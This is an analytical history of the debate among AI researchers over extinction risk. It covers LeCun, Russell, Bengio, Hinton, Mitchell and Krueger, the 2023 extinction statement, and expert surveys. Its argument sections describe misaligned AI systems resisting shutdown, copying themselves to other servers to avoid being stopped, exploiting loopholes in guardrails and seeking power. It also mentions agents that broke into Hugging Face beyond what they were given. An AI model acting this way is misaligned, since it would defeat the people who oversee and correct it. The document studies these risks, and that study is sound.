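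Facebook's experience supports Russell's view that competent people do choose bad objectives, so "nobody would be that stupid" is not a safe assumption. It also supports LeCun's view that people can correct a bad objective, although the system Facebook corrected had no means of resisting. LeCun himself eventually suggested that he and Russell agreed that designers can't foresee every consequence of an objective and must be able to change it, but disagreed about the risk of building a very powerful system whose objective nobody could change.

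LeCun proposed that if an AI system became too clever for people to set its objectives, they could build an equally powerful system to do it, like the discriminator in a generative adversarial network. In such a network, a generator makes images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones, so each improves in response to the other. Bengio pointed out that if the discriminator stays fixed, the generator learns to produce a single kind of image that fools it. A learned judge has biases, and a system optimized hard enough to satisfy it will exploit them. Researchers had seen this problem in their own experiments, and it applied to LeCun's proposal too.

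Bengio thought people would probably deal with misaligned objectives eventually, but he could not be sure. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of success and Russell was not. A 0.1 percent chance of failure is a large risk if failure means human extinction, since it amounts to about 8 million expected deaths. Bengio also worried that greedy or careless people could release dangerous AI even if good safeguards existed, and that people would have less time to react to mistakes as systems became more powerful.

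The thread meets the standard used here for an exchange, because LeCun, Russell, Bengio and Zador identified the steps they disagreed about, gave reasons and answered each other's replies. After it, critics could no longer accurately say that leading researchers had never engaged with the argument. LeCun first claimed that machines would have no drive to protect themselves, then that designers would keep that drive under control, which is a different and more defensible position.

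He also argued that the discussion was premature because essentially no AI system was autonomous. Developers trained systems in advance, he wrote, and the systems then carried out their tasks without regard to the objective. Nobody had a good design for a machine that could come up with new strategies to reach a goal in the real world, and until someone did, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". His description of AI was fair in 2019. Developers now sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks on real computers, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face found a way in that nobody had given them.

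## Warnings and rebuttals from leading researchers, 2023 and 2024

In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton left Google after ten years and began telling interviewers that AI might threaten human survival. Yoshua Bengio was giving similar warnings by then, but Yann LeCun thought both of them were wrong. The three had shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, the technology behind modern AI.

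### What changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds

In a remark quoted by DW, Hinton said he had expected AI more intelligent than people to be at least 30 to 50 years away. "I have suddenly switched my views," he said in another interview, quoted by Fortune (2023). One reason was the new abilities of chatbots. *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023) describes how Hinton turned down a television interview with the line "Fox News is an oxy moron" and then asked ChatGPT to explain the joke. ChatGPT answered that he was calling Fox fake news. When he pointed out the space before "moron", it astonished him by adding that he was comparing the channel to the addictive drug OxyContin.

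His other reason came from comparing computers with brains. In a talk reported in Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Hinton said that language models have far fewer connections than a brain but know a thousand times as much as a person. He thought this was partly because copies of a model can share what they learn. During training, many copies of one network read different texts, each works out how the strengths of its connections should change, and all of them apply the combined result. People have to use language to share what they learn, and it carries a few bits per second. At ten bits per second, a person would need about 50,000 years to dictate the trillion or so numbers that make up a large model.

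Hinton went a little too far when he said of a model's copies that "whenever one learns anything, all the others know it". That was true during training, but the copies of ChatGPT that people talked to in 2023 didn't update themselves from those conversations. His comparison explains how a network can know more than any person, but it doesn't show that the network can judge which research problems matter.

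In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, a June 2023 blog post, Bengio said he used to agree with people who thought it was too early to work on the problem. They argued that nobody could have written airplane safety rules before the Wright brothers, which is close to what Ng had said about Mars. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then led Bengio to shorten his estimate of the time until superhuman AI from 20–100 years to 5–20 years.

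Both men had therefore changed their minds about AI's capabilities. Neither cited new evidence that AI systems would acquire unintended aims, and Bengio had already worried about that in his 2019 argument with LeCun. Selman had described the same pattern among the researchers who changed their minds after the 2009 panel. Expecting capable AI sooner is a sensible reason to start worrying, since a danger ten years away needs attention that one eighty years away may not. But it gives no new reason for worry to anyone who already expected capable AI and thinks people will control it. LeCun made this point himself in an interview with The Hub (2023), saying that Hinton had only just begun to think about consequences that others had considered for a long time.

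Hinton also accepted three of the other premises. He thought companies would keep developing AI and giving it more to do because neither Google nor Microsoft, and neither the United States nor China, could stop without falling behind the other. On misdirection, he gave a short version of Omohundro's argument that a system able to set its own subgoals will find that more control helps with almost any goal. He thought correction could fail because a system that had read "everything Machiavelli ever wrote" could talk people into doing what it could not do itself.

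He said little in these interviews about AI speeding up AI research, and his warning doesn't depend on it. Like Krakovna, he could expect people to lose control even without an intelligence explosion. Bengio accepted all five premises, but made his case for acceleration mainly in 2024.

### Why the 2023 statement had only 22 words

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported more than 350 signatories in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center's *Statement on AI Risk* also lists Russell, Barto, Legg and Horvitz, who had chaired the 2009 panel whose members proposed reassuring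 the public. LeCun did not sign, and according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), neither did the leaders of Meta, his employer.

Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the nature of the risks and the remedies, and that a menu of 30 proposals would have diluted the message. He also told Fortune that people might object to small details in a longer text (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*). Hendrycks thought many researchers worried in private and believed they were almost alone, and the center hoped to make it common knowledge that others shared their concern.

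Critics complained that the signatories had explained nothing. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted that they had not said what the risks were. This is correct, and by the standard used here the sentence is a statement. It also doesn't commit anyone to the argument about losing control. A biologist who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus could have signed it while expecting every AI system to obey its owner.

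But the list of signatories showed that respected people were worried, and it was better evidence of this than Scott Alexander's 2015 list because everyone on it had agreed to the same sentence. The center did not publish how many people had declined to sign, so readers could not tell from the list how common the worry was.

People then overstated what the list showed. In its press release, the center announced that the signatories were "establishing the risk of extinction" as one of the world's most important problems, but signatures cannot establish that. Less than two weeks later, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told governments that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, object that he glossed over deep divisions among those experts.

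### Bengio's poll

Hinton and Bengio did give arguments elsewhere, and Bengio's are the most detailed. In his 2023 FAQ he answered 22 objections, after first inviting readers to estimate four probabilities:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI system that a midsize company can afford.
- B: if so, someone will deliberately tell such a system to do something catastrophic.
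- C: if A is true, someone will instruct a system in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: if A is true and B or C happens, existing defenses will prevent a catastrophe.

He combined them as follows:

risk = P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

If B and C are independent, the expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one of them happens. A reader who gives A, B and C a 50 percent chance each and D an 80 percent chance gets 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.2, or 7.5 percent.

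This exercise is useful because it makes people say where they disagree, but the result is not the probability of losing control. B is about misuse, and without it the same reader gets 5 percent. The formula also leaves out acceleration. D counts only existing defenses, although if a midsize company can afford a superhuman system, so can the police and security software companies. Bengio recognized elsewhere in the FAQ that safe AI could help against dangerous AI. If readers had estimated the chance that future defenses would work, some would have gotten a much lower risk.

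### Two of Bengio's replies

In his 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio wrote that many of the reassurances he had heard were "intuitions of people who feel certain that there is no danger", the same complaint that this history is testing. Of the 13 objections he answered, only the first five clearly deny one of the premises. Most of the others are about policy, such as whether treaties can work or whether China would get ahead. Bengio didn't name or quote the people who held each view, so readers can't check whether he chose the best version of it.

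One objection was that AI may match people but never go far beyond them. Bengio replied that it only has to match the best human AI researchers. Once a company has trained one such system, it can run hundreds of thousands of copies continuously, and these could take AI from human level to superintelligence, perhaps within months. As in Solomonoff's model, no single machine has to outperform a whole research community.

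How fast the copies would make progress depends on how much each doubling of the workforce speeds up research. If a company with 1,000 researchers added 199,000 equally good copies, its workforce would be 200 times as large, which is between seven and eight doublings. If each doubling raises the pace of research by a third, the company works about nine times as fast, and four years of progress take a little over five months. If each doubling raises the pace by only a tenth, the company works about twice as fast, and the same progress takes about two years. The gain per doubling could well be small, because the copies would have to share the company's chips both to run and to do experiments. Copies of one system may also have the same blind spots. Bengio showed that AI researchers could be very numerous, but he didn't estimate how much they would accomplish. He and Hinton discussed these limits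 in the 2026 paper they wrote with Chan.

Another objection is that the worry resembles Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as if God exists, because an infinite reward outweighs any sacrifice, however small the chance of getting it. Critics say that people who warn of extinction make the same mistake by letting an enormous loss make up for a tiny probability. Bengio replied that the probability isn't tiny. He cited a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause extinction-level harm.

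Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president, was one of about 20,000 researchers invited to take the survey. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he declined because he thought many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already feared extinction. If others like him also declined, 5 percent is probably too high. That figure also covers permanent and severe disempowerment, not just extinction.

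Bengio's reply still holds despite this. Even if the survey's figure were 50 times too high, the chance would be 0.1 percent, and people spend a great deal to prevent much smaller and less likely disasters. But the reply can't persuade someone who thinks one of the premises is false, because a median of other people's estimates is not an argument for any of them. Bengio agreed that such estimates were not enough to drive policy.

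Bengio's own FAQ contains a better version of the objection. Philosophers have long answered Pascal's wager by pointing out that a different god might punish believers. Similarly, fear of extinction might lead governments to monitor everyone's computer use and cause a different kind of catastrophe. Bengio answered that authoritarian governments make worse decisions about AI, so protecting democracy also reduces the risk of extinction. That gives governments a reason to choose precautions carefully, but it doesn't show that they will.

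In May 2024, Bengio, Hinton and 23 co-authors, including Russell, Krueger and the former AAAI panelist Sheila McIlraith, published "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" in *Science*. They saw no fundamental reason for AI progress to stop at human level, and wrote that AI was already helping to speed up its own development through programming and chip design. They thought competition would lead companies and armies to give AI important roles, and that a system with undesirable goals might win people's trust and copy itself to other servers to avoid being stopped. They estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety, and asked large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on it.

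The article is a reasoned answer because it gives grounds for every premise. But it is only a few pages long, much of it is about policy, and it barely discusses the replies that skeptics had made. Bengio's essay is a better source for those replies.

### LeCun's turbojets

At a public Munk Debate in Toronto on June 22, 2023, LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, debated Bengio and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Two thirds of the audience believed beforehand that it does, and a few percent moved toward the skeptics by the end.

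In his interview with The Hub before the debate, LeCun called AI safety "just another engineering problem". He said engineers had made turbojets extremely reliable, but nobody could have done that in 1930, before they knew how to build one. He expected developers to begin with systems much less intelligent than people, test them on computers they could switch off, and improve them step by step. If they found they could not make such a system safe, he said, they would not build it.

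LeCun's comparison of AI to turbojets is a good answer to anyone who thinks safety must be perfect from the start. But engineers made jets safe largely by studying failures, and a failed engine doesn't hide its fault from investigators or stop them from grounding the fleet. LeCun's method works if developers can notice and survive their mistakes with AI. The failed correction premise is that they can't, and LeCun needed a reason to reject it that the turbojet comparison doesn't provide.

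LeCun cited nuclear-powered cars and Project Orion, an American plan for a nuclear-powered rocket, as evidence that people give up dangerous technology. These are real examples, but a 1963 treaty banning nuclear explosions in space did much to end Orion, so Orion also supports Bengio's case for regulation. And people still built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. In *Facing AI extinction*, a *New Scientist* article from April 2023, Krueger imagined an AI system with a 99 percent chance of making its owner phenomenally rich and powerful and a 1 percent chance of escaping and killing everyone. He thought many people would use it.

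LeCun also repeated his 2019 claim that machines won't have a drive to dominate, adding that baboons have one and orangutans don't. Russell had already answered that claim with the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which would have a reason to resist being switched off even without such a drive, because it couldn't fetch the coffee if it were off.

LeCun responded to the argument about acceleration by saying that every exponential process eventually levels off, though he said he did not know when that would happen. He is right that such processes level off, but AI could far exceed human ability before then.

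LeCun called large language models "intrinsically unsafe" and said they would remain so if they ever reached human level. He was not worried, because he thought they lacked essential components and bet that better-controlled systems would replace them within five years. He and Bengio therefore agreed that the systems companies were then building would be dangerous if they became capable enough, but disagreed about whether they could. The bet runs until 2028, but at the end of 2026 the leading AI systems are still language models, and they now reason and plan, which LeCun had said they could not do.

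LeCun had described his alternative in a 2022 paper, "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence". The system would predict the results of its possible actions and choose the actions that scored lowest on a cost function. Its designers would fix part of that function permanently and could use this part as a guardrail, for example by heavily penalizing harm to people. An advantage is that the system would check every plan against the guardrail before acting. LeCun told The Hub that nobody had built it, so he did not know if it would work.

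In a 2024 essay, Bengio objects directly to guardrails of this kind. Suppose developers give a system a goal and a safety rule. Nobody can write a complete description of unacceptable behavior, so the rule is only an approximation. If the system can easily reach the goal without violating any interpretation of the rule, there is no problem. If it can't, it will search for an interpretation that permits what it needs, as a company's lawyers do with tax law. A sales agent told to keep customers from leaving, and never to lie to them, might make the cancellation page almost impossible to find.

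This explains why a rule that works in ordinary tests may fail when a task is hard. LeCun could reply, as he did in 2019, that designers will notice the loophole and add another term. The dispute again depends on whether designers will notice in time, and neither man had evidence about that for systems much more capable than those of 2024.

### Mitchell on intelligence and goals

At the Munk Debate, Mitchell argued that scenarios of a rogue superintelligence were speculation that existing AI did not support. She had previously criticized the idea of a machine smart enough to defeat humanity but too stupid to understand what people ask for. In "Why AI Is Harder Than We Think" (2021), she argued that human intelligence is closely tied to the body, emotions and culture, and that nothing in psychology or neuroscience suggests anyone could separate it from these and give it an arbitrary goal.

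Mitchell's argument is stronger than the one Brooks made in 2017, which assumed that a system that understands people's wishes will act on them. Mitchell gave a reason to doubt Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Bengio answered both arguments in his FAQ, published two days after the debate. He wrote that a system can understand what people want and still not do it, just as some people ignore their own compassion, and that AI researchers routinely change the goals of learning machines.

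Language models give some support to each side. They learn human attitudes along with human knowledge, as Mitchell's view would suggest. But people have undone much of the safety training of models with public weights through a little further training, and the models kept most of their other abilities. In these systems, at least, willingness to do harm can be changed fairly easily without much change in ability.

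Mitchell's demand for evidence was reasonable in June 2023, when almost nobody had tested whether AI systems resist correction. But as Krueger pointed out, no safe experiment can settle whether a system would kill everyone. Researchers can still test whether weaker systems deceive people or evade shutdown, as they did in the studies that Uuk and colleagues later reviewed. Both sides of the debate could be right, because Mitchell was mostly asking what existing systems showed, while Bengio and Tegmark were mostly asking what future systems might do.

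Tegmark told The Hub that companies that keep human managers will lose to those that let AI decide, and that the same goes for armies and governments. People would then give up control one decision at a time, even without a sudden acceleration in AI progress. LeCun's argument about the drive to dominate doesn't apply to this scenario, because the machines wouldn't have to want anything.

### Present harms, and motives

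Some critics objected more to the attention the premises were getting than to the premises themselves. After the extinction statement, the computational linguist Emily Bender wrote, in a post quoted by Meyer, that people should worry about the real harm companies were doing in the name of AI and "not abt Skynet", the murderous machine in the *Terminator* films. Meyer was more concerned about slow damage to society, like the damage social media does.

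A person can hold this view while accepting that the risk is real. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* calls extinction by a rogue superintelligence unlikely but not impossible, and recommends debating solutions to real challenges instead. That recommendation is about how to spend time, which is a separate question from whether the argument for the risk is sound. Someone has a good case for it if they think the chance of extinction is one in a million, but not if they think it is one in twenty.

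Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) recommends spending most effort on urgent harms, while conceding that superintelligence would be extremely risky without progress on alignment. It considers this advice safe because it finds "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of a human technician. By late 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code at the leading companies, so the advice now needs a different justification.

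Bengio replied that nobody tells climate scientists to ignore future sea levels because droughts are happening now. He also thought that publicity about extinction risk had done more for regulation of present harms than any earlier effort, and cited the interest of Joe Biden and Rishi Sunak. He had worked on AI's social harms for years, so critics could not fairly say he ignored them. But the climate comparison is imperfect, because droughts and rising seas have the same cause and largely the same remedy, while rules against biased hiring software do nothing to stop a system from deceiving its developers.

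In 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether concern about existential risk from AI displaces concern about its present harms by showing headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people. Those who read about existential risk became more concerned about it, but they remained just as concerned about present harms. This is good evidence about public opinion, but Hoes and Gilardi did not measure how legislators spend their time or how funders spend their money, which were a large part of the complaint.

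Other critics attacked the motives of people who gave the warnings. Meyer thought the lack of detail suited executives such as Sam Altman of OpenAI, because the sentence made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who accused some executives of wanting regulation to protect them from new competitors. Bengio also questioned the motives of regulation's opponents, writing that many were rich people and companies with money at stake.

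These suspicions are a reason not to take Altman's or Andreessen's claims on trust, but they don't affect whether a misaligned system would hide its aims. They also apply much less well to Hinton, who had left his job at Google, and to the more than 100 professors who had signed the statement. Hinton offered a gentler explanation, saying that optimists and pessimists differed in temperament and that he was "mildly depressed". If so, his mood may explain how he weighs the risk, but other people can still examine the reasons he gave.

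### Krueger's explanation

Krueger, a machine learning researcher then at Cambridge, initiated the extinction statement. When he entered the field, around 2012, he knew the argument that AI systems would seek power and resist shutdown, and he assumed that researchers had good reasons not to worry. After ten years he concluded that their reasons were mainly cultural and historical. AI had disappointed people several times, so by 2012 most researchers had narrowed their ambitions to specific tasks and stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers dismissed them as ignorant and their worries as science fiction, though in Krueger's experience the researchers often did not know the arguments themselves.

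Krueger had been more sympathetic to researchers in an earlier post, *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails*. He suggested that they had never given the argument "the time of day", and that this might even be reasonable. Nobody can study every alarming claim, so people use rules of thumb to decide which ones to examine, and this argument fails many of them.

Some of the history fits Krueger's claim. Horvitz and Selman's interim report mentioned Asimov but not Omohundro, and Ng answered a fear of evil machines that the main arguments do not involve. But LeCun, Mitchell, Chollet and McDermott all knew at least part of the argument and rejected it for reasons they could state. Bengio is even harder for Krueger to explain. He had discussed instrumental convergence with Russell in 2019, yet by his own account he changed his mind because of ChatGPT, which suggests that he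 already knew the argument but had thought the danger was distant.

Supporting Krueger's explanation would require evidence that researchers who dismiss the risk often can't describe the argument correctly, and that learning it makes them more concerned. Surveys have begun to measure how familiar researchers are with the arguments, but finding more worry among those who know the argument isn't enough, because worried people are more likely to read about it. A better test would teach the argument to a random half of a group of researchers and compare their views with those of the other half several months later. If the researchers who were taught it did not become more worried, Krueger would be wrong about the main cause. Even if they did, the argument could be persuasive but mistaken.

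## What AI researchers say when asked, 2013 to 2026

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared a prize for the same work and still disagreed about the danger, so the views of famous researchers are a poor guide to what most AI researchers think. Silence is also a poor guide, because researchers may keep their views private for fear of ridicule. A doctoral student told Field and colleagues that academics who bring up an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Surveys can reach researchers who stay silent, but someone who ticks "unlikely" doesn't give a reason, so a survey can show what researchers believe but not whether they have an answer to the argument.

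The result also depends on whom the pollsters ask. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups in 2012 and 2013 how likely AI was to far surpass human level within two years of reaching it. The median answer was 10 percent overall but 5 percent among top AI researchers, as Scott Alexander noted on his blog Slate Star Codex. Fisher and Severini object that only 31 percent of those invited replied, and that about 68 percent of respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run. People who attend a conference on general AI probably take the prospect more seriously than their colleagues.

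### The same question in three surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, avoided this problem by writing to researchers who had recently published at leading machine learning conferences. In its 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, it showed a random subset of respondents the same short argument and asked how likely they thought it was to be "broadly correct". The argument was that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and that this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. The answers come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

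| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the survey (response rate) | 352 (22%) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| Answered this question | 232 | 386 | 299 |
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 20% | 23% |

In 2016, 29 percent called the argument likely or quite likely, and 50 percent called it unlikely or quite unlikely. In 2023 the figures were 29 and 47 percent. With about 300 answers, the margin of error on 29 percent is about five points, so these surveys don't show that opinion changed. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* from October 2025 still described the results as "coming soon", so the 2023 answers are the newest available.

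The table shows that most respondents in 2023 gave the argument at least about an even chance of being right, but fewer than a third thought it likely. If we split the middle group in two, as Alexander did for 2016, about 40 percent thought it more likely than not. The least common view was that the argument is almost certainly right. Researchers who dismiss the argument in public and those who take it seriously therefore both speak for a large part of the field.

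ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) combined the respondents' forecasts of when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The year by which this had a 50 percent chance of happening moved from 2060 to 2047 in a little over a year. Researchers came to expect capable AI sooner without becoming more convinced that it would speed up its own development. Hinton and Bengio had described their own changes of mind in much the same way.

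The question's wording limits what we can learn from the answers. Respondents had to assume that AI already does nearly all research, so their answers test only the acceleration premise. The question also concerns technology in general, which is harder to speed up than AI software because drugs need trials and factories take time to build. And the argument is only that the feedback loop "could" have this effect, so a respondent can agree with it while doubting that it will.

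AI Impacts asked other respondents, more concretely, how likely technological progress is to become dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten, once machines outperform people at every task. In all three surveys, the median answer was 20 percent within two years and 80 percent within thirty. Respondents also gave a median chance of 10 percent that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of that point. Alexander, who disclosed that the survey's lead author was his girlfriend, could not explain why this version was so much less popular than the argument itself. The shorter deadline and the word "could" probably explain some of the difference. The typical respondent seems to expect a very large acceleration eventually but doubts that it will be sudden.

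### What they think about control

The surveys also included Russell's summary of the case for misdirection and instrumental convergence. In 2016, 39 percent of respondents called the problem he described very important or one of the most important in the field. The share rose to 58 percent in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and was 54 percent in 2023. Over the same period, the share who thought the problem more valuable to work on than other problems in AI grew from about 8 to 31 percent. Ng's view that such work was premature had become less common.

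In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers which traits at least some leading AI systems would have by 2043. Most respondents (82 percent) thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. But the median respondent gave less than an even chance that any would "take actions to attain power", the only one of the eleven traits rated so unlikely. Researchers seem to accept Wiener's concern about machines pursuing goals in unintended ways more readily than Omohundro's concern about machines seeking power.

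The best-known result is the one Bengio cited, the median 5 percent chance of extinction or severe disempowerment. This number is less reliable than it looks. Another group of respondents estimated the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10 percent. The second median shouldn't be higher, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome. AI Impacts first thought the difference might be noise, since only 149 and 162 people had answered the two questions in 2022. But it appeared again in 2023 with 1,321 and 661 answers, so describing how the disaster would happen probably makes it seem more likely.

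Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates estimated the size of existential risks from AI. Their answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when the question included example odds of other rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, so the effect on them may be smaller. Still, it is safer to read "5 percent" as "unlikely, but worth worrying about" than as a measurement.

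Dietterich's refusal to take part raised a different worry, that skeptics stay away and leave the result too high. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by not mentioning risk in the invitation and by offering each respondent $50. A tiny informal poll suggested that perhaps a tenth of nonrespondents had stayed away because of their opinions, though AI Impacts thought that figure unlikely. Even if it were right and all of those people would have answered zero, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the answers received, assuming the other nonrespondents think like the respondents. AI Impacts reports that the answer at that percentile is still 5 percent. Refusals like Dietterich's would have to be much more common to change the result.

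Prominent researchers answered much like other respondents. Among all respondents, 58 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, compared with 56 percent of those with more than 10,000 citations and 48 percent of those who had worked in their current field for 20 years or more.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, only 35 percent said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38 percent preferred faster progress. Opinion may have shifted, but the two surveys asked different questions. We also can't infer which premises researchers accept from their wish to slow down, since they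 could want it because of jobs or misinformation.

### Twenty-five interviews

Field and colleagues invited 182 people to be interviewed about automated AI research, and 25 took part. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes each and took place in August and September 2025. Seven participants worked at leading AI companies and four had left such companies. Nine were academics, including five doctoral students, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits.

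Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen said it would make other risks worse, and 17 feared that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it. Six worried that whoever automated research first could gain lasting power over everyone else.

Yet 16 of the 25 expressed doubts about explosive growth. Since 20 considered automated research a grave risk, at least 11 people must have held both views. The two are consistent because people could lose control of research that speeds up only moderately.

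Among the reasons for skepticism, limited computing power came up in 11 interviews and limited data in five. Fifteen interviewees distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. One doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart, and that a model trained on past work learns what is typical rather than what is exceptional. This is a reasoned answer to the capability premise. A former company researcher said that people inside the laboratories had heard such arguments for years and that the arguments had "turned out to be false". That record is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what AI can't do, but it doesn't address the student's argument.

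Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvement, while academics more often saw fundamental obstacles. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports three explanations interviewees gave for this difference: people who believe in the technology go to work for the companies, company researchers see its progress firsthand, and the companies have a financial interest in hype. All three could be true, but only the second is a reason to trust company researchers more than academics.

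Academics have incentives too, so some of their skepticism may be professional habit, just as some of the companies' confidence may be salesmanship. A professor told Field and colleagues that in academia, "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". A company researcher said that academics avoid the subject for fear of losing funding, whereas laboratory staff said their leaders encouraged them to discuss it.

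Field and colleagues found ten of their 25 interviewees through earlier participants' recommendations and through contacts from MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers that also funded the study. People in those networks are more likely to be worried. But even if all ten were among the 20 who named automated research as a severe risk, ten of the other 15 named it too, so the networks alone can't explain the majority. Field and colleagues also asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them.

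But the other 15 were not typical AI researchers either, because Field and colleagues chose people who had published on self-improvement or on AI systems that do research, or who had taken part in workshops on related subjects. The 157 people who weren't interviewed may have been less interested or less worried. The interviewers also asked how automated research compared with other risks from AI, so a person could rank it first while thinking all of these risks are small. "Twenty of 25" is therefore useful evidence about people close to this work but not an estimate for the whole field. The contrast between companies and universities is even less certain, because it compares seven people with nine.

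### Does knowing the arguments make people worry?

Krueger had claimed that researchers who dismiss the risk often don't know the arguments for it. In 2022 Vael Gates, then a researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had published at one of two leading machine learning conferences. About three quarters had heard of AI safety, but only about four in ten had heard of AI alignment. Gates explained the arguments for misalignment and instrumental convergence and asked the researchers what they thought of them.

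The researchers were divided. Some replied that developers would solve alignment problems as part of their normal work, or would find faults by testing systems before release. Others said that people would design objectives that gave systems no reason to resist being switched off. LeCun had given similar answers in 2019. Most of these researchers had probably never written about the subject, but many could give a reason for their view when someone explained the argument and asked.

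Field measured familiarity with AI safety concepts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, although 78 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with safety concepts.

This supports the first half of Krueger's claim, that many researchers don't know the main concepts. It doesn't show that learning them would make people worry, since worried people are more likely to read about the risk. Something else may also cause both. A researcher who expects human-level AI within ten years, for example, has more reason to worry and read about it than one who expects it in a century. Researchers can also know an argument without knowing the term for it. One could understand why Russell's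 coffee robot would disable its off switch without having heard of "instrumental convergence".

The AI Impacts survey gives some evidence against ignorance as the main cause. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of machines smarter than people gave the same 5 percent median for extinction or severe disempowerment as the whole group. According to Grace and colleagues, people who had thought more about AI risks seemed to give higher numbers. But researchers who have barely considered the question don't generally dismiss it when asked.

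In 2023, 55 percent of the AI researchers asked said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Krueger, by contrast, attributes the lack of worry to ignorance of the arguments, but neither explanation shows whether the arguments are right.

Gates contacted the researchers again five or six months after the interviews. About half said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and about 15 percent said it had led them to do something new at work. This suggests that hearing the arguments can matter. But Gates had no comparison group who had talked about something else, and people may tell a friendly interviewer that a conversation was important when it made little difference. A lasting effect could also mean that someone found the arguments weaker than expected.

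### Eight weeks of argument

In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, published *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The study tested whether people disagreed mainly because they hadn't heard each other's arguments, in which case a long discussion should bring them closer together. It included 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were skeptical. The concerned participants were experts on AI or its risks, while most of the skeptics were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions on many subjects.

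Over eight weeks they read each other's arguments, discussed them and forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The concerned group's median fell from about 25 to 20 percent, while the skeptics' rose from about 0.1 to 0.12 percent. The gap in percentage points shrank by a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group moved, but that group's median was still more than 150 times the skeptics'.

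The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, or a similar group would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Even the answer to this question was expected to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one point.

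The two sides were much closer about the distant future. The skeptics gave a median chance of 30 percent that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40 percent. Severe harm included major falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those for 2100. But they show that most of the skeptics thought advanced AI could be dangerous. Much of the disagreement seems to have been about how soon it could cause serious harm.

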